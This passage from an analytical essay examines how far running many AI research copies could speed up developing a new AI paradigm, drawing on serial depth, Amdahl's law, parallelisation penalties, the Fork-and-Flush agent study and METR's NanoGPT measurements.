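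Each problem had a clear score and needed only one graphics chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two other models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored smaller gains, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If a search tested thousands of bad ideas without repeating experiments, many would appear to work by chance.

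An AI model also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty and found none with a major component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the problems may not have required one.

The evidence on unusual ideas is less encouraging. In the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. According to Kanke, the AI ideas lost their advantage when researchers carried them out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with human papers and found that expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Zhong and colleagues interpret these as weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. They may well be right about most of them, but the reviewers were predicting success without running the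 experiments, and experts might also have given diffusion models a low chance of success in 2015.

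## Which parts of building a paradigm must happen one after another

Once researchers find a good idea, developing it takes several rounds of experiments, because they can't plan each round until they know the results of the last. An idea's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. If a new paradigm needs eight rounds and each takes at least three months, it will take at least two years to develop, however many AI researchers work on it.

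Extra copies help only until there are enough to run all of a round's experiments at once. Suppose a project needs 10,000 experiments, and 1,250 of them can run at once in each of the eight rounds. If each copy runs one experiment at a time, 100 copies need 25 years, while either 1,250 or a million copies need two years.

We can't tell how many steps had to happen one after another just from how long an idea took. Diffusion models, for example, took five years to become popular, although the chain of discoveries was short.

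### Finishing sooner or attempting more

Computer designers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a share *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

In his example, AI makes 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, but the whole job only about 1.65 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before.

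*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) pairs Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, under which people with more computers can take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. Gustafson's law fits the search for a paradigm better, since a million copies can look into far more directions in three months than a thousand can. Amdahl's law matters more once one direction looks promising and the company wants to develop it quickly.

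### The parallelisation penalty

Economists usually use a single number, λ (lambda), to account for the difficulty of working in parallel. In their growth models, *N* researchers working at the same time do *N*^λ times as much research as one. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many do a thousand times as much.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses λ = 0.6. Its model attributes half of the progress in AI software to labour and half to experiment compute. Multiplying 0.6 by one half gives 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. Forethought considers values from 0.15 to 0.6 plausible for this combined exponent. The table applies the formula to larger increases, with compute held fixed.

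| Combined figure | Speed-up with 30 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 63 | about 4,000 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of less than five for a 30-fold increase, but by a factor of about 500 for a millionfold increase. The answer for a mass search therefore depends on an uncertainty that hardly matters in an ordinary forecast.

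### Why history doesn't settle λ

Past growth in the number of researchers says surprisingly little about λ. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and the models describe this with a second number, β (beta). Leaving compute aside, the growth rate of a technology at level *S* is proportional to

*N*^λ / *S*^β

Suppose the number of researchers in a field grew 16-fold while its technology improved 256-fold at a steady rate. The top and bottom of the fraction both grew fourfold if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and both grew 16-fold if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so the two pairs of values explain the steady rate equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a millionfold, progress would speed up a thousandfold with the first pair and a millionfold with the second.

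Forethought considers Epoch AI's data on computer vision the best available. In those data, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. This figure is a ratio of two growth rates, so it can't separate λ from β. Forethought accepts that its evidence is mostly about the ratio, so it varies the penalty for parallel work independently in its simulations.

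A sudden change in the number of researchers would be more informative, but fields normally grow over years. Their tools improve over the same years, which may partly explain why the extra people could find useful work. An estimate of λ from such a period may not hold if a company adds a million researchers in a month without better tools.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful work

In July 2026 Trammell argued that the usual formula goes wrong for very large numbers of researchers, whatever the value of λ, because it implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. If one team could do the job in a year, the formula with λ = 0.5 implies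 that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

He therefore sets a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. Adding researchers speeds up progress until the field reaches that limit, and any more add nothing until someone raises it. If AI research could use 10,000 copies at a given moment, a company with a million would gain nothing from the other 990,000.

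Part of the ceiling comes from serial depth, since many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. The rest comes from coordination, because copies have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a million copies form about 500 billion.

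AI copies won't need to talk in pairs, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over research, but only once. Raising it further would require continued improvements in what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and software that organises AI agents into teams.

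What happens next depends on how quickly this technology improves.

| How quickly the ceiling rises | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as quickly as the supply of research effort | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer |
| Only quickly enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

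Earlier work mostly left out this question. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* examines whether an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research the AI then produces. Trammell accepts that runaway progress with fixed inputs requires such an improvement, but says it isn't enough if the ceiling rises too slowly.

He argues convincingly that a ceiling exists, but he has no estimate of how high it is. He says researchers have barely studied it, and he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. The ceiling probably also differs between stages of the search for a paradigm. Copies working on a thousand unrelated ideas hardly need to coordinate, so a company might be able to use very many of them. Developing a single new training method involves fewer separate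 tasks, so the ceiling there could be much lower.

### An experiment that could measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. He suggests speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code is public. Volunteers compete to train it to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and between May 2024 and spring 2026 they cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps.

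The fixed period matters because it separates the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which are mixed together in the historical record. All the groups would start from the same code, so ideas would be equally hard for each group to find. If 1,000 agents made hardly more progress in a week than 100, the extra agents must have duplicated work or got in one another's way. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether the extra agents helped more.

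His technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds a second test, which uses the existing records. If two past improvements work equally well with or without each other, different people could have found them at the same time. If the second helps only once the first is in place, people probably had to find them in order. A researcher could check this by removing old improvements from the code one at a time and measuring how well the others still work. The length of the longest chain of improvements that depend on one another would be a rough estimate of the serial depth of 77 records.

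The two tests would replace guesses about λ with measurements, at least for up to a few thousand agents. They would not settle how long a new paradigm takes to develop, because NanoGPT's record holders have been improving an existing kind of model.

### One long run, four short ones, or both

*Fork-and-Flush*, an October 2026 study by Microsoft researchers, comes closest so far to comparing serial with parallel work by research agents. A company with a fixed budget can give it all to one agent, which can build on its own results for a long time. Or it can split the budget between several agents and keep the best result, but then each agent has less time to build on its results. *Fork-and-Flush* tested both strategies and a third that alternates between them.

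The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a space, scheduling jobs, breaking a form of encryption, tracing pollution in groundwater and designing the smallest program that can sort pictures to a required accuracy. A computer scored every submission. Each run had a budget of about $60 to $1,000, and the longest runs took more than four days.

Single runs tended to stop improving at very different levels. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent ended with best scores between 68 and 100, and further spending didn't close the gaps. To find out why, the researchers had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, and used its judgements to map the submissions. Each run's submissions mostly stayed in one small region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin. An agent would choose an approach early and spend the rest of its budget refining it, even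 when another run had found a much better one.

The alternating strategy works like this:

1. Start four agents separately, and give each about 6 per cent of the budget.
2. Keep the one with the best score, and let it continue alone until the total spending reaches a third of the budget.
3. Make four copies of its files, and give each copy to an agent with an empty conversation. Each again gets about 6 per cent.
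4. Keep the best and let it continue alone. Repeat the split at two thirds of the budget.

Copying is the "fork" and clearing the conversation is the "flush". The new agents inherit the work but not the reasoning that led to it, so they are freer to do something else with it.

The table gives average scores, rescaled so that each task counts equally. The middle column is the share of the budget spent on the line of work that led to the final result, calculated from the schedule above.

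| Strategy | Budget spent on the winning line of work | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 100% | 0.47 |
| Best of four short runs | 25% | 0.54 |
| Alternating | about 46% | 0.78 |

One long run, the strategy with the longest unbroken line of work, did worst, so giving an agent more time to build on its results isn't enough if it keeps building on the same idea. Four separate runs did only slightly better, because three quarters of their work was wasted. On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately. The full method scored 0.71 on these tasks, and one long run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation without making copies scored 0.55, and making copies without clearing the conversation scored 0.57.

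On the shape-packing task, the map shows one agent escaping its basin. After the early part of a run, no single agent had moved more than 4.4 units on the map between consecutive submissions. When one run split into four, three of the new agents stayed within a unit of where they started. The fourth jumped 43 units on its first submission, and its line of work finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for the single runs.

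The averages make the method look more consistently useful than it was. Rescaling makes small and large gains look alike, but the alternating strategy raised the score from 23.7 to 57.5 on one task and only from 72.59 to 72.81 on another. It lost on the encryption problem, where a single agent working without interruption did best. This may be because the problem required a long argument that an agent couldn't easily pick up from files alone.

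### From idea basins to paradigms

The best strategy needed both variety and a chain of work, which is some evidence that developing a paradigm does too. A million copies that each make one short attempt would resemble the four short runs on a much larger scale. They would be better used in repeated rounds, each starting from the best work of the last. These rounds must happen in order, so the work would still have serial depth.

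But a jump between idea basins is much smaller than a jump between paradigms. Every agent had a set goal and could check its score any number of times. The study never used more than four agents at once, so it can't show how quickly the benefit of adding agents would fade.

The rule for choosing between agents might hinder a new paradigm. The program discards each new agent that doesn't overtake the other three within about 6 per cent of the budget. A method that starts out worse than the old one would usually be discarded, as it would in successive halving.

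In a smaller test in the same study, the researchers gave three models logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Runs of the same model differed most when the model did about half as well as a specialised program. On easy puzzles all the runs succeeded, and on very hard ones they all failed in much the same way. If inventing a paradigm is far beyond a model's ability, its copies may not vary enough for any method of choosing between them to help.

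### Agents that advance quickly and then stall

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that pick apples. A robot works quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The robot gets ahead at first, but once it has picked all the apples it can reach, adding a second robot of the same height doesn't help.

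In their model, a fraction *h* of the apples is within the agent's reach. (They write this as λ, but it has nothing to do with the penalty for parallel work.) People find the remaining apples at rate *r* for each unit of money, and agents find the ones they can reach at rate *s*. After spending *x* on people and *y* on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

*h* × e^(−*rx* − *sy*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*rx*)

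The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people pick. The table uses invented values: agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people (*h* = 0.4, *r* = 0.1, *s* = 1).

| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
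| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 1 million | 40% | 100% |

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that a company should spend on agents first, then switch to people once the agents' returns fall to the same level as people's. Each new generation of models can take the work further, so progress comes in jumps. They estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied program by about as much as a week of professional work, but they write, "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." Elsewhere in the same essay, they give the estimate as a month rather than a week.

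The NanoGPT records fit this description. AI agents are credited in four of them, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Two of these contributions made training about 1 per cent faster by reorganising calculations. By comparison, people working on NanoGPT invented Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, which cut training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it in models thousands of times larger.

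In July, METR (2026) measured how far agents get before they stall. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of work to make NanoGPT's training 1 per cent faster. It then ran agents on the March version of the code, spending more than $10,000. The best of them kept up with people for roughly the first $3,000, an improvement of a little over 1 per cent, and then fell behind. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

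The estimate of what people cost is very rough. METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the level at which the agents stalled. Stronger models have also appeared since. More fundamentally, nobody knows whether an agent has stalled because the remaining ideas are beyond its ability or because it is stuck in an idea basin. The fork-and-flush results suggest that idea basins cause some stalls, since agents using the same model got further after losing their old conversations.

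The model also treats every apple, or discovery, as independent of the others. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in real research, one discovery often makes others possible. If agents could build on easier discoveries, many small steps might take them further than the model allows, although this would take time. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have particular trouble with pretraining, where finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. A replacement for today's way of training models would probably have the same problem.

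### Can copies think faster instead?

An owner can use extra computing power to make each copy faster instead of running more copies. Speed avoids the penalty for parallel work, because a copy that thinks 30 times as fast can take 30 steps one after another in the time a normal copy takes one. In Forethought's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Doing both makes progress 15 times as fast.

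This changes the best use of a large computing budget. In Genewein and colleagues' example, the same resources could run 100 million copies, or a million copies each running a hundred times as fast. With λ = 0.6, the million faster copies provide about six times as much effective research labour, and they are easier to coordinate.

But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. If thinking and coding take up half of each three-month round and training takes up the other half, copies that think 30 times as fast would cut the round to just over a month and a half. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking could only halve it.

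### Starting the next round early

With enough copies, a company doesn't always have to wait for one round to finish before starting the next. It can list the possible results of the first round, prepare a different second round for each, and run them all alongside the first. When the first result arrives, the company keeps the matching second round and ignores the others. If each round has ten possible results, running two rounds at once takes 11 experiments instead of two. Running eight rounds in pairs this way takes as long as four rounds, but uses 44 experiments instead of eight.

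The number of experiments rises steeply as more rounds run at once. Running all eight together would take more than 11 million, which the available computing power might not allow. This approach also works only if the true result is on the list, and the results that lead to a new paradigm may be ones nobody listed.

Testing many combinations of changes at once is a more promising way to save rounds. Researchers who test one change at a time need several rounds to learn how changes work together. With 20 possible changes there are 1,048,576 combinations, so a million copies could test almost all of them in one round if each test were small. Such a search would have found the pair of changes that made diffusion models work. But it would help only with changes that somebody had already thought of, and developing a paradigm also means thinking of new ones in response to surprises.

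### Shorter rounds

Better tools can shorten each round too. A training method that is twice as efficient can produce the same model on the same chips in half the time. Forethought examines whether the time needed to train new models would hold back rapid progress, assuming that developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the models. Under that assumption, training time changes its forecasts by at most two percentage points. But its model assumes smooth progress and leaves out radical changes of paradigm, so it can't be used to estimate how long a new method would take to yield such gains.

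The next table applies these replies one after another to the example of eight rounds.

| What changes | Length of a round | Rounds in sequence | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 8 | 24 months |
| Copies think 30 times as fast | 1.55 months | 8 | about 12 months |
| Training also takes half as long | 0.8 months | 8 | about 6 months |
| The company also runs two rounds at a time | 0.8 months | 4 | about 3 months |

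On these assumptions, two years shrink to about three months, so serial depth is a weaker objection than it first appears. But most of the time saved comes from faster thinking and faster training, and only the last row depends on having more copies. The three replies also don't apply to some steps. For example, if the new paradigm ran badly on existing chips, the company would have to design new ones and wait for a factory to make them.
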